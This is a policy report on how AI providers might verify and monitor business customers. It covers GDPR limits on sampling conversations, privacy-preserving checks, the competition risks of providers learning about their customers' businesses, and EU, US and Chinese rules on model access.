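OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention for a particular customer and model after giving written notice. In one arrangement, it then keeps the content encrypted on its own systems and bars human review unless the law requires it. Its terms allow it to keep flagged content and "a sample of requests" for automated safety review. OpenAI already samples requests in some form, but it does so to find dangerous content rather than to compare the sample with what the customer declared.

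### Whose purpose does the monitoring serve?

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data for the controller, following its instructions. When the furniture shop's chatbot answers a question about a late delivery, the shop is the controller and the provider is its processor. OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* (2024) is the kind of contract the GDPR requires between a controller and a processor.

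Monitoring fits that relationship badly. A provider that tests whether the shop lied about its purpose is investigating its own client, which is hardly following the client's instructions. A processor that decides for itself why to use the data becomes a controller for that use. Even if the shop agreed to the monitoring in its contract, it cannot tell the provider to stop, so the agreement looks more like a condition of sale than an instruction. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* already divides the data in this way, placing usage details such as token counts, IP addresses and safety-filter triggers under terms between two controllers.

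A controller needs one of six legal grounds for using personal data. Shoppers cannot give meaningful consent to monitoring they have never heard of, so the provider will normally rely on its "legitimate interests". It must show that its interest is real, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that the interest outweighs the effect on the people concerned. Preventing fraud is a recognised interest.

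The second condition favours sampling. If 200 conversations a month are enough to test the shop's purpose, the provider will struggle to justify keeping all 12,000 for that test alone. It could choose 200 at random as they arrive and never store the rest. It would then be unable to look back after discovering a stolen key, or to compare wording across thousands of linked accounts, as Anthropic did with the distillation campaigns. The provider has a separate case for keeping more conversations for those aims, and it should have to make that case.

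**Reuse.** The GDPR generally allows a company to use personal data for a new purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the original one, the person consents, or a law provides for it. The rules are more lenient for statistics and research, so publishing totals of how businesses use a model is easier to defend than training the next model on the same conversations. OpenAI does not train on API data unless a customer opts in, and Anthropic says that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. Google makes an exception on the Gemini Developer API for training models that it uses to enforce its policies. *Terms of (Ab)Use* found looser terms at six consumer AI services, which could use what people typed for a wide variety of purposes at the provider's discretion.

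The GDPR has stricter rules for information about health, religion, politics, sexuality and a few other subjects. A legitimate interest alone does not justify processing this information, and the exceptions, such as explicit consent or a specific law in the public interest, hardly fit random monitoring. A shopper who asks a chatbot for a bed that is easy to get out of after a hip operation has given it health data. If one conversation in 100 contains something like this, a random sample of 200 has about an 87% chance of including at least one.

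The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these rules broadly. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the prohibition covers a whole set of mixed data if the set contains one sensitive item that the company cannot separate out during collection. A provider might instead rely on a 2019 case about search engines, where the court accepted that an operator handling so much of other people's text cannot check every page in advance. No court has yet said which case is closer to AI monitoring. A cautious provider would use software to remove names and medical details before any text enters the sample, although the software would first have to process those details.

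### Why a hashed code can still identify someone

A business customer can hash a user's email address before sending it to the provider as an end-user identifier. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation. The hash is still personal data for the business, because the business can always use its customer list to identify the person.

Coded data is not automatically personal data for every company that receives it. In September 2025, in a case about the EU's Single Resolution Board, the Court of Justice held that this depends on whether the recipient has means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the person.

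An AI provider often has the means to identify the person behind a code. It receives the code together with the conversation, and shoppers give their names, addresses and order numbers when they ask about deliveries. OpenAI also has the email addresses of a vast number of ChatGPT users. It could hash those addresses and look for matches with codes that its business customers had hashed without a secret value. Nothing suggests that OpenAI does this, but the ability counts. Mixing a secret value into the hash prevents the matching, but the provider can still see any names in the conversation.

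The provider also uses the code to treat one person differently from others, since blocking a code stops one student from using the tutoring app. Under the GDPR, singling a person out is one sign that data is personal, even if nobody knows the person's name.

The code might not be personal data in the hands of an accountant who receives only a monthly count of codes, or a thief who steals a list of salted codes without any conversation text. A gateway that forwards both the code and the conversation is in much the same position as the provider.

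If the code is personal data, the shopper has rights over it, including the right to ask what data a company holds about them. But a shopper who writes to OpenAI usually won't know the code, and OpenAI may be unable to find their conversations without it. The GDPR doesn't require a company to collect more information just to answer such a request. In practice the shopper has to ask the shop, which can work out the code.

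### Checking requests without reading them

The simplest remedy is to have only software review the sample and tell the provider how many conversations did not fit the customer's purpose. Without a human reviewer to clear up false alarms, the provider needs a threshold that honest customers rarely cross. In the earlier example, raising the threshold from 10 to 13 off-purpose conversations in 200 would make the flags accurate enough to act on without anyone reading the conversations.

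With the higher threshold, the provider misses more of the smaller mismatches. An account with mismatches in 5% of its conversations reaches a threshold of ten in about 55% of months, but a threshold of 13 in only about 20%. A classifier that always misreads one trade's work, such as a recruiter's CVs, would also go uncorrected unless the customer could see the flagged conversations and complain. OpenAI's scheme allows this, because the customer has the full alert and can choose to share the text in an appeal. *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse*, in The Indian Express, noted that OpenAI gave few details about how it would handle false positives when it previewed the scheme.

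Automating the review does not remove the legal duties, since software that reads a conversation is still processing it. Automation can even add a duty, because the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they seriously affect a person. That restriction would not cover the loss of a furniture chatbot, but it might cover a freelancer who loses their only account.

Anthropic's Clio describes groups of similar conversations instead of individual ones. For a purpose check, a provider could use a summary of one account, such as "orders 60%, returns 25%, assembly 13%, other 2%". This reveals little about any one person if thousands of shoppers use the account, but if the only user is, for example, a lawyer working alone, it describes how that person used the model that month. Like Clio, an account summary would also miss a single dangerous question.

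A verification company could examine a user's passport, delete the images and return only "yes", so the AI provider would never hold the document. But the provider then could not tell whether the same passport had opened 20 accounts, and detecting that is most of what makes an ID check useful. The verifier could solve this by returning a code derived from the passport and the provider's name. OpenAI would get the same code each time the passport was used, and Anthropic would get a different one, so the two could not match their users by comparing codes.

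Governments could also act as the verifier. EU member states are due to offer their citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet lets its holder prove one fact without showing a whole identity document. OpenAI and Anthropic currently refuse digital IDs, so they would have to change their rules to accept the wallet.

An outside firm could also read sampled requests and tell the provider only whether they fit the declared purpose. This seems worse, because another company would read private conversations and the provider could not check the firm's mistakes. It makes more sense for a hospital, which could use an organisation that already has permission to see patient records.

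Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A purpose check could run there.

1. The processor measures the program it has loaded and signs the result.
2. The customer's software compares the measurement with the one it expects, and sends encrypted requests only if they match.
3. The program decrypts the requests inside the protected area, labels a sample and compares the totals with the purpose record.
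4. Only the result leaves, for example "31 of 200 outside the declared purpose".

This loses about as much detection as any automated review, and it replaces the provider's promise not to look with a technical barrier. Computing directly on encrypted data would be a stronger barrier but is far too slow. According to *OpenPcc* (2026), one such system produces about 0.2 tokens a second, so a 300-token answer would take about 25 minutes.

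The barrier has weak points. In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to the machine extracted keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that cost under $1,000. A cloud company has that access to its own machines. The measurement also proves only that the expected program is running. Publishing the program lets criminals study how to pass its checks, but if the provider keeps it secret, the customer knows only that the same program is running as before. *OpenPcc* found the privacy claims of Google's sealed system hard to verify.

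In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the unsolved problems. Appeals may be the hardest of these for a purpose check. If the software wrongly flags a hospital, the hospital can most easily clear itself by showing the provider the conversations it adopted the sealed system to protect.

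## What do the checks cost in competition?

A business customer that fills in a purpose record reveals its plans to a provider that may be planning to sell the same thing. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell coding tools that compete with tools built on their own models. According to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* (2026), shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell specialised legal and financial software, fell sharply after Anthropic added tools for those fields in February 2026. A customer that distrusts one of the main providers has few comparable alternatives, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held almost 90% of the market for business customers at the end of 2025, according to an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Brookings cites.

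### What a provider learns about its customers' businesses

Suppose a start-up sells software that reviews leases for letting agents and runs on a provider's model. Most of what the provider collects to check the start-up would also interest a competitor.

| What the provider collects | Why a safety reviewer wants it | What a competitor could learn from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated purpose, with updates | To see whether the requests fit | What the start-up will launch next |
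| Daily volume | To notice a stolen key | How fast sales are growing |
| End-user identifiers | To block one user and spare the rest | How many agents use the product and how many come back |
| Tools the model can call | To notice a new ability, such as sending texts | Which property databases the product relies on |
| Sampled requests | To check the topics | The instructions that make the product work |

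If the start-up checks 2,000 leases in January and 9,000 in June, and 90% of January's user codes still appear in June, the provider knows that letting agents want the product and keep using it. The start-up would normally show investors those figures only under a confidentiality agreement.

A provider could learn some competitive information about its customers without any checks. The FTC, which enforces US consumer and competition law, warned in January 2024 that companies selling access to models could infer their customers' "scale and precise growth trajectories" through their APIs, and that taking competitively significant information from business customers might count as unfair competition. Asking customers how they intend to use a model also reveals their plans for products that have no traffic yet. Recording each customer's line of business lets the provider group its accounts by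 market and rank those markets by growth.

Some of the loudest warnings about this come from the heads of Microsoft, Salesforce and Palantir, which compete with the AI providers. But customers worry too. Will Wilson, who runs the code-debugging start-up Antithesis, told Semafor in July 2026 that it is uncomfortable to send a company's intellectual property to someone who "might be trying to replace you", but said he was not scared of Anthropic. Lawfare considers software and law among the most exposed industries because what their staff type into a model is close to what they sell.

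The laboratories say that they do not use business customers' data to compete with those customers. Holmes and Drew, in *Are AI Providers Really a Threat to Their Customers*, consider the real threat subtler than copying, and point to the high-level usage data that providers can collect and the chats that customers choose to share. In the lease example, a provider could see that lease checking is growing without opening a conversation, and a promise not to train on customers' data would not prevent this.

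### Customers that became competitors

The public disputes between providers and their customers are about access, and none involves evidence that a provider built a product from a customer's requests.

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off access to Claude for Windsurf, a start-up that makes a coding tool, after reports that OpenAI was buying the company. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also mentioned limited computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. OpenAI never completed the purchase.

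Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself, whose engineers had been using Claude Code to test GPT-5 before its launch. Anthropic called this use a direct violation of its terms. OpenAI said it had used the access for industry-standard benchmarking and safety improvements (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). A record of OpenAI's stated purpose would not have settled the dispute, because "safety testing" could have been a true description and the same tests would still have shown OpenAI how its upcoming model compared with a competitor's.

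Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service", which includes training competing models. The Google and OpenAI restrictions that Brookings quotes cover only the development of competing models. Brookings points out that Anthropic could apply its wider wording to any coding, legal or financial app that runs on Claude. In 2024, 16 of the 30 developers that Klyman examined prohibited building a competing service. Under Anthropic's terms, a customer that records its purpose honestly may give Anthropic evidence for removing it, and each product that Anthropic launches exposes more customers to the ban.

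OpenAI had a commercial reason to stop supplying models to Cursor, as well as a reason that any careful provider might have. Cursor is a coding tool that offers several companies' models. SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Musk's companies had violated contracts before. It also mentioned "a new level of accountability" for the use of Astra, its next model.

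A bank would also review a customer whose owner had changed, and Shah and colleagues listed a change of ownership among their warning signs. But Cursor's new owner competed directly with OpenAI, and Cursor competes with OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Outsiders cannot tell how much the change of ownership and the competition each influenced OpenAI's decision. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that the company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reported that Anthropic said it would increase computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, so the cut-off might mainly have helped another provider.

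In early December OpenAI dropped its plan to cut Grok Build's access in return for stronger protections on how SpaceX can use its models and their outputs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. Stricter terms might have been enough in August too, although SpaceX may have accepted them because of the threat of a cut-off.

### Amazon and its sellers

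The closest precedent for the information problem comes from online retail. Amazon runs a marketplace for independent sellers and also sells goods there itself. In July 2019 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, began investigating how Amazon used the sellers' data. In November 2020 it set out its preliminary view that Amazon's retail staff could see non-public figures on independent sellers, such as their orders, revenue and visits to their offers. It also found, on the same preliminary basis, that these figures went into automated systems that helped Amazon decide what to sell and on what terms. The Commission was concerned that Amazon could watch what sold and so avoid the risk independent sellers take when they spend their own money to find out whether people want a product.

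Amazon disagreed but offered commitments, which the Commission made binding in December 2022 without finding that Amazon had broken the law. Amazon promised not to use non-public data about independent sellers, or data derived from it, in its competing retail business in the European Economic Area. The promise covers employees and automated tools, and both Amazon's own-label goods and the brands it resells. It lasts five years, during which an independent trustee monitors compliance, and the Commission can fine Amazon up to 10% of its annual turnover for a breach.

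Amazon already had an internal policy against using data on individual sellers, but in April 2020 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that employees had found ways around it. In one case they looked at sales figures for a type of car-boot organiser, nearly all of which came from a single seller.

Much of this would suit AI providers. A provider could keep collecting the data it needs for safety and promise not to use that data, or anything derived from it, to decide which products to build or how to price them. The promise should cover derived data because a ranking of the fastest-growing markets, for example, is built entirely from customers' records even though it contains none of them. A trustee could check the promise against logs of who opened which data.

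Other parts of the Amazon case would be harder to apply to AI providers. Amazon's retail arm makes its own decisions about what to stock, so an outsider can identify the decisions that the data must not influence. But an AI provider builds its own products on the same model it sells to customers. If safety staff use the start-up's leases to teach a classifier not to flag harmless contracts, the provider's own legal tool also gets fewer false alarms, even though nobody has done anything improper. The Commission's case also rested on Amazon's dominance in Germany and France. The Commission generally considers dominance unlikely below a 40% market share, and Menlo Ventures put Anthropic, the largest of the three American providers, at 40% of the business market and OpenAI at 27%. Those are not European figures, but they suggest that dominance would be harder to establish in a similar case against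 an AI provider.

### Small firms, foreign firms and rivals

A small firm needs about as many hours as a large one to complete a check. Suppose an application for special access takes 40 hours of staff time at $50 an hour, or $2,000. That adds a third to the annual bill of a firm that spends $500 a month on the model, but only 0.03% to the bill of a firm that spends $500,000 a month. A purpose record that takes 15 minutes would cost either firm about $12, so almost all of the burden comes from the heavier checks.

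Some customers cannot pass the checks however much they spend. OpenAI's business check can require a tax or registration number, which a volunteer open-source project or a research group spread over four universities may not have. A member of the group could pass the identity check, but that would not help where OpenAI also requires the business check. OpenAI also limits how many organisations one person's ID can verify, which is a problem for a founder with two companies. ID checks newly exclude firms in served countries whose only director has a passport that the provider does not accept. They make no difference to firms in countries that the provider does not serve, which already had no access.

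The criteria for trusted access favour established organisations more openly. OpenAI's biology programme is for institutions that already have a service agreement, and it requires a named person who watches for insider threats, which suits a large organisation better than a company of four. Daybreak, the cybersecurity programme, favours applicants who can strengthen the wider ecosystem, which helps a security company with thousands of clients more than most small firms. There are good reasons for these criteria, since a thief could steal access from a firm with poor security. But a large firm that gets the better model first will have more to show the reviewers next time, so its advantage grows.

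Daybreak's restriction to internal use affects competition more directly, because a start-up cannot yet sell a security scanner built on it. OpenAI, which introduced its own agent for finding vulnerabilities, Aardvark, in October 2025, does not have to apply for access. It has a genuine safety reason for the restriction, because it could not easily tell who was using the start-up's scanner. But the start-up has to wait while OpenAI can develop and sell its own product, and outsiders cannot tell from the delay alone whether OpenAI's only motive is to protect its lead.

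### Losing customers to a provider that asks less

Strict checks can also drive away a provider's customers. Customers notice the extra work immediately, while most of the people the checks protect from scams aren't customers. Suppose two providers each have 10,000 business customers, each worth $1,000 a year in profit, and full checks drive 3% of a provider's customers to a competitor that doesn't check. If only one provider checks, it loses $300,000 a year in profit to the other. If both check, those customers have no reason to switch. Each provider might therefore accept checks if the other had to run them too, but neither wants to start alone. OpenAI said it ended its application reviews in 2022 because they caused friction for developers, which is consistent with this reasoning.

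That is the main economic argument for common rules, but customers could still avoid the checks by switching to an open model that they run themselves. Brookings quotes Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm a16z, who estimated an 80% chance that a start-up seeking the firm's money uses a Chinese open model. That is one investor's impression, and Brookings says large companies' own developers use these models little. Still, stricter rules on American providers may affect which models start-ups use more than which start-ups get checked.

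Rules that apply to all providers also cost small ones a larger share of their revenue. If the checks need ten staff at $100,000 each, they cost 20% of revenue for a provider that earns $5 million a year and 0.02% for one that earns $5 billion. A large provider could therefore support strict rules partly because they keep newcomers out. Limiting the rules to the most capable models would spare most small providers and give up relatively little safety, because offenders gain less from weaker models.

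### When checks keep honest customers connected

Checks can also protect customers from losing access because of someone else. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI, whose staff had been using Claude through Cursor, and Cursor kept offering Claude to its other users. If Anthropic had not been able to tell xAI's requests from the rest of Cursor's traffic, it would have had to keep serving xAI or cut off all of Cursor's users.

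A provider that cannot distinguish a hospital's security tester from a ransomware crew will probably refuse dangerous capabilities to both. Large security companies may be able to negotiate an exception, so small ones lose the most from a general refusal. It is therefore fairer to compare trusted access with refusing everyone than with admitting everyone. A consultancy that spends 40 hours on an application is at a disadvantage against a bigger competitor, but it is better off than if nobody could apply, provided it has a realistic chance of approval.

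### Walls, credentials and appeals

Investment banks separate the staff who advise on mergers from the staff who trade shares, and an AI provider could likewise separate its safety staff from the people who design and price its products. Only safety staff could open the purpose records and the labels for each customer. The provider would log every access, and an outside auditor could compare the log with the provider's product launches.

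The senior managers who run both sides are harder to wall off, so they should see only totals. Even a total can reveal a customer's figures if that customer accounts for most of it. Statistical offices withhold a figure when one company accounts for too much of it. A provider could withhold figures for any market where it has fewer than 20 customers or where one customer sends more than half the requests. This would cost little, and a provider could start before any law required it. But without the auditor, customers would have to trust that the provider was following these rules.

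To check the lease start-up, the provider needs to know who its users are, which tools it connects and which uses it rules out, but not its launch dates, prices or clients' names. It is harder to decide how precisely a customer should state its request volume. A broad band such as "up to 10,000 requests a day" reveals less than a forecast, but it also lets someone with a stolen key make more requests before exceeding it. The furniture shop has little to hide and should give its exact limit, while a start-up in a crowded market might reasonably choose the band.

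A biotechnology firm could show its unpublished research plan to an independent body, which would tell the provider only that the firm is genuine and that its work justifies the access. This would protect the firm's plans but not its sales figures, since the provider would still handle the traffic. The body would also need people who can judge a research plan, which is far harder than comparing a face with a passport. A body that charges applicants would have a reason to approve them.

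**Reusable credentials.** Under the same assumptions, a security firm that applies to three providers spends 120 hours. It might spend 50 if it could complete the full process once and show each provider the result. Reusing the result could also let it change providers more quickly after a dispute. Large companies already have part of this convenience. Avivah Litan of Gartner told IT Brew in 2025 that Microsoft's sign-in for OpenAI's models integrates with enterprises' identity systems, and that OpenAI's own ID check is simpler but less suited to enterprises.

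If one provider wrongly revokes a shared credential and the others follow, the firm loses every provider at once. The credential should therefore contain facts, such as the firm's registration and the date of its last check, and each provider should make its own decision. Providers would also have to agree on who pays if the facts are false.

In 2024, 8 of 14 developers disclosed whether users could appeal against enforcement, and 7 disclosed whether they gave reasons for it, according to figures that Klyman cites. A provider could state the ground for a refusal, such as identity, misuse, ownership or competition, without revealing the signal that led to it. A provider that did so would have to either admit refusing a competitor for commercial reasons or lie about it. If it cited safety, the customer could contest that specific claim, ideally before someone who does not work on the provider's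 products.

Customers also need time to switch providers. Cursor had eleven weeks' notice and then an extension, while Windsurf said it had less than five days. A provider has to act immediately when it finds a fraud in progress, but a change in a customer's ownership is rarely that urgent.

*AI Neutrality* (2026), a report from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, recommends banning unreasonable discrimination between similarly situated customers. Under such a rule, OpenAI could still refuse Cursor because of its new owner's record, as long as it would also refuse a travel agency whose new owner had broken contracts. Brookings supports the idea but doubts that Congress will adopt it soon. Even without a law, a provider could publish its grounds for refusal and keep a record of its decisions for an auditor to compare. At first, the auditor would have few comparable cases, because few customers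 resemble Cursor.

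## What does the law require, and of whom?

Neither EU law nor US federal law appears to require model providers to ask business customers what they will use a model for and to check their requests against the answer. The checks described so far rest on contracts, so a provider can drop them at any time, as OpenAI did with its application reviews in 2022. Lawmakers have regulated some of the surrounding steps, but mostly for other purposes, such as product safety in Europe and export control in the United States.

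### Intended purpose in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, and a system's category usually depends on its "intended purpose". Article 3 defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A program sold for ranking job applicants is high-risk, so its maker must manage its risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The maker of a spelling checker has almost no obligations under the Act.

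The definition suits products with one job. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, so its provider would have to list nearly everything to state an intended purpose. Legislators therefore gave such models a separate chapter, in which duties depend mainly on capability. For example, the Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, and its provider then has extra duties.

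*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) is a voluntary code that independent experts wrote to help providers comply with the EU AI Act. It includes a form for documenting a model. In the section on intended uses, a provider may instead list the uses it prohibits, which gives a customer little information beyond the usage policy.

A definite purpose appears only when somebody builds a product. When the furniture shop connects a model to its website, the shop becomes the provider of an AI system under the Act, and that system's intended purpose is to answer shoppers' questions. This is roughly what the model provider would want as a stated purpose, but the Act does not require the shop to pass it on.

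If the shop also uses the model to rank job applicants, it takes on the high-risk duties too. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on a legal checklist for this kind of system. They place final responsibility on the company that builds the recruitment system, not on the model's supplier. But the builder often depends on the supplier for the technical information it needs to show compliance.

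The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* reports that an amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the duties for recruitment and similar uses to 2 December 2027. From then on, makers of most high-risk systems will have to enter the intended purpose in an EU database, much of it public. A model provider could look up a recruitment firm there and compare the entry with the firm's traffic, without asking the firm. This would help only when the use is high-risk and the customer obeys the law.

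The Act gives sellers of finished assistants a reason to prohibit high-risk uses but not to check whether customers comply. If a customer turns such an assistant into a high-risk system, the original seller normally has to help with documentation. The seller avoids this duty by clearly stating beforehand that customers must not make that change, and does not have to check whether any of them did.

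### What providers owe their customers

Under Article 53, a model provider must give firms that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. Companies that sign the Code promise to answer a customer's request for more information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances, and to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years. They can still protect their trade secrets.

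Customers have no comparable duty to the model provider under the Act. The furniture shop can ask how well the model handles Dutch and expect an answer within a fortnight, but the provider can require the shop to say what it is building only through its contract. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has also opened a channel for customers to report providers. Providers don't need a similar channel because they can close a customer's account.

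### Vetting and monitoring in the Code

The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. They promise to assess specific dangers, including help with biological or chemical weapons and with cyberattacks, and to reduce them to an acceptable level. The chapter lets providers choose their safeguards. Its examples include limiting API access to vetted users at first, then widening it gradually as monitoring shows how people use the model, and filtering requests and answers.

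Signatories must also monitor a model after release, and can again choose their own methods. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, and gathering information about breaches of the provider's use restrictions.

This does not amount to KYC. The closest measure is vetting users, which is optional, and nothing in the chapter requires a provider to record a customer's purpose or compare requests with it. A provider could meet its commitments with good filters and without knowing its customers' names. Those commitments would hardly cover the parcel gang's scam texts, which are a crime but not a systemic risk.

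The Code can, however, make a voluntary check harder to drop, because signatories have to write their safeguards into a safety framework and then follow it. If a provider cites customer vetting as the reason its strongest model is safe enough to sell, it would presumably have to keep vetting customers or show the AI Office that something else works equally well.

### Enforcement since August 2026

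Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*.

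The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered safety and security, including how providers monitor their models' use after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. But Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) says the 30-odd companies were answering questions about safety. It reported in October that the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and that a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

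The AI Office's safety questions may matter more for KYC than anything in the Act's text. Providers publish little about how they monitor customers, but they now have to describe it to the Office, and they risk a fine if the answer is misleading. The Office will probably know which providers can detect a stolen API key or a returning banned customer, even if the public does not.

The EU AI Office could also order a particular provider to vet its customers if an evaluation raised serious concerns about a model. It has not publicly done so. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written before enforcement began, cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That would be enough staff to examine the procedures of a few dozen providers,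 but not their customers' accounts.

### The American proposal on cloud customers

The closest US rule to a customer check never took effect. It goes back to January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers, after hackers linked to Russia broke into government networks. The Biden administration later added the training of powerful AI models to the plan (Allison and Triolo, *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, 2024).

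The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would have required American cloud companies to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the network addresses it used. They would also have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer or exercised substantial control over it. They would have kept these records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, and made sure that their foreign resellers ran the same checks.

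American customers were exempt, but in practice a cloud company would have had to ask every customer whether they were American to apply the exemption. Customers training large models would also have faced questions about their plans and security practices. Cloud companies cannot see most of this themselves, and the i2Coalition, an industry group, argued in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that they should be able to rely on what customers certify. That would have had the same weakness as asking customers to state their purpose without comparing it with their traffic.

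The Commerce Department's proposed rule would probably not have covered access to a finished model. It applied to services on which the customer can run software "that is not predefined", and a shop that sends questions to a provider's model is not running its own software on the provider's service. Slack, Duffy and colleagues point out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the department's definition was broad enough to include proxy services and domain name services, so a small web company might have had to identify its foreign customers while a provider selling its best model through an API did not.

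Officials expected to finish the rule by the end of 2024, but they don't seem to have issued a final version. In January 2025, Trump revoked the Biden order behind the rule's AI part. The earlier order rests on a national emergency over cyberattacks that he has extended until April 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). The department could therefore probably revive the identity checks without asking Congress.

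### The June letter and the November rule

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted access to models directly. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use its Fable and Mythos models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Another company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get past the safeguards and use the models to write working attacks on software. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

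Providers' current checks would not have solved this problem. A business check shows where a company is registered but not its staff's nationalities, and a hashed end-user identifier does not reveal a user's nationality. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of every student using the tutoring app.

Two weeks later the department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and inform it of any malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The last promise resembles a bank's duty to report suspicious customers, except that it binds one company and comes from a negotiation instead of a statute. In the same weeks, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model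 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

The legal basis for the letter was doubtful. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely, without receiving the software itself, is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the letter set aside. Because the department withdrew the controls before a court ruled on them, nobody knows whether it could lawfully do the same again.

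Under a department rule in force since 19 November, an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will rent more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The limit is the computing power of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

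The exporter cannot avoid the rule by not asking whether a foreign data centre complies. If the data centre cannot or will not show that it does, the department presumes that the exporter knew of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A model provider could likewise count a customer's refusal to explain odd traffic against them, though it should allow for customers who are bound to secrecy.

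The November rule also makes an exception based on purpose. A data centre may exceed the limit without a licence if the Chinese company uses the computing power only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, and the exporter reports the arrangement. Systems that generate new content do not qualify, so someone has to establish how the computing power is being used.

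The rule also covers data-centre customers that train or provide models for companies from restricted countries, including China, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A firm that rents chips abroad and sells access to a model may therefore have to tell its data centre who its own large customers are. This is the closest current American rules come to a KYC duty on model access, but it concerns nationality and volume, not fraud.

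Congress has been slower. The Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department clearer authority over remote use, had passed the House but not the Senate by mid-November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. A bill from June would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)). Another would have the government write guidance against the bulk copying of American models, as Johnson (2026) reported in October in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. Neither of the last two bills would require providers to identify their customers.

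### Real names in China

China comes closest to a general duty to verify users' identities. Its rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, cover software that generates text, images, sound or video. Providers must verify users' real identities with a mobile phone number, an identity card number, an organisation's official registration code or the state's online identity service. They may not let unverified users publish through the service. Because Chinese phone numbers are tied to identity documents, a provider can meet the duty by texting the user a code, which takes far less effort than a passport and selfie check.

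China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. An early draft repeated the real-name requirement from older rules. The final text dropped it, but the older rules still apply. The Measures require providers to sign agreements with registered users. Providers that find a user doing something illegal with the service must warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep the records and report to the authorities. In the EU and the United States, most of this is a matter of company policy.

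The Interim Measures cover services for the public in mainland China, including those offered through an API. They do not cover firms that use a model only internally. A business that builds a public product on someone else's model also counts as a provider, so a Chinese tutoring app built this way has to meet the rules itself. It also has to register with the local internet regulator and show users which model it runs on, so the state can see which products depend on which model.

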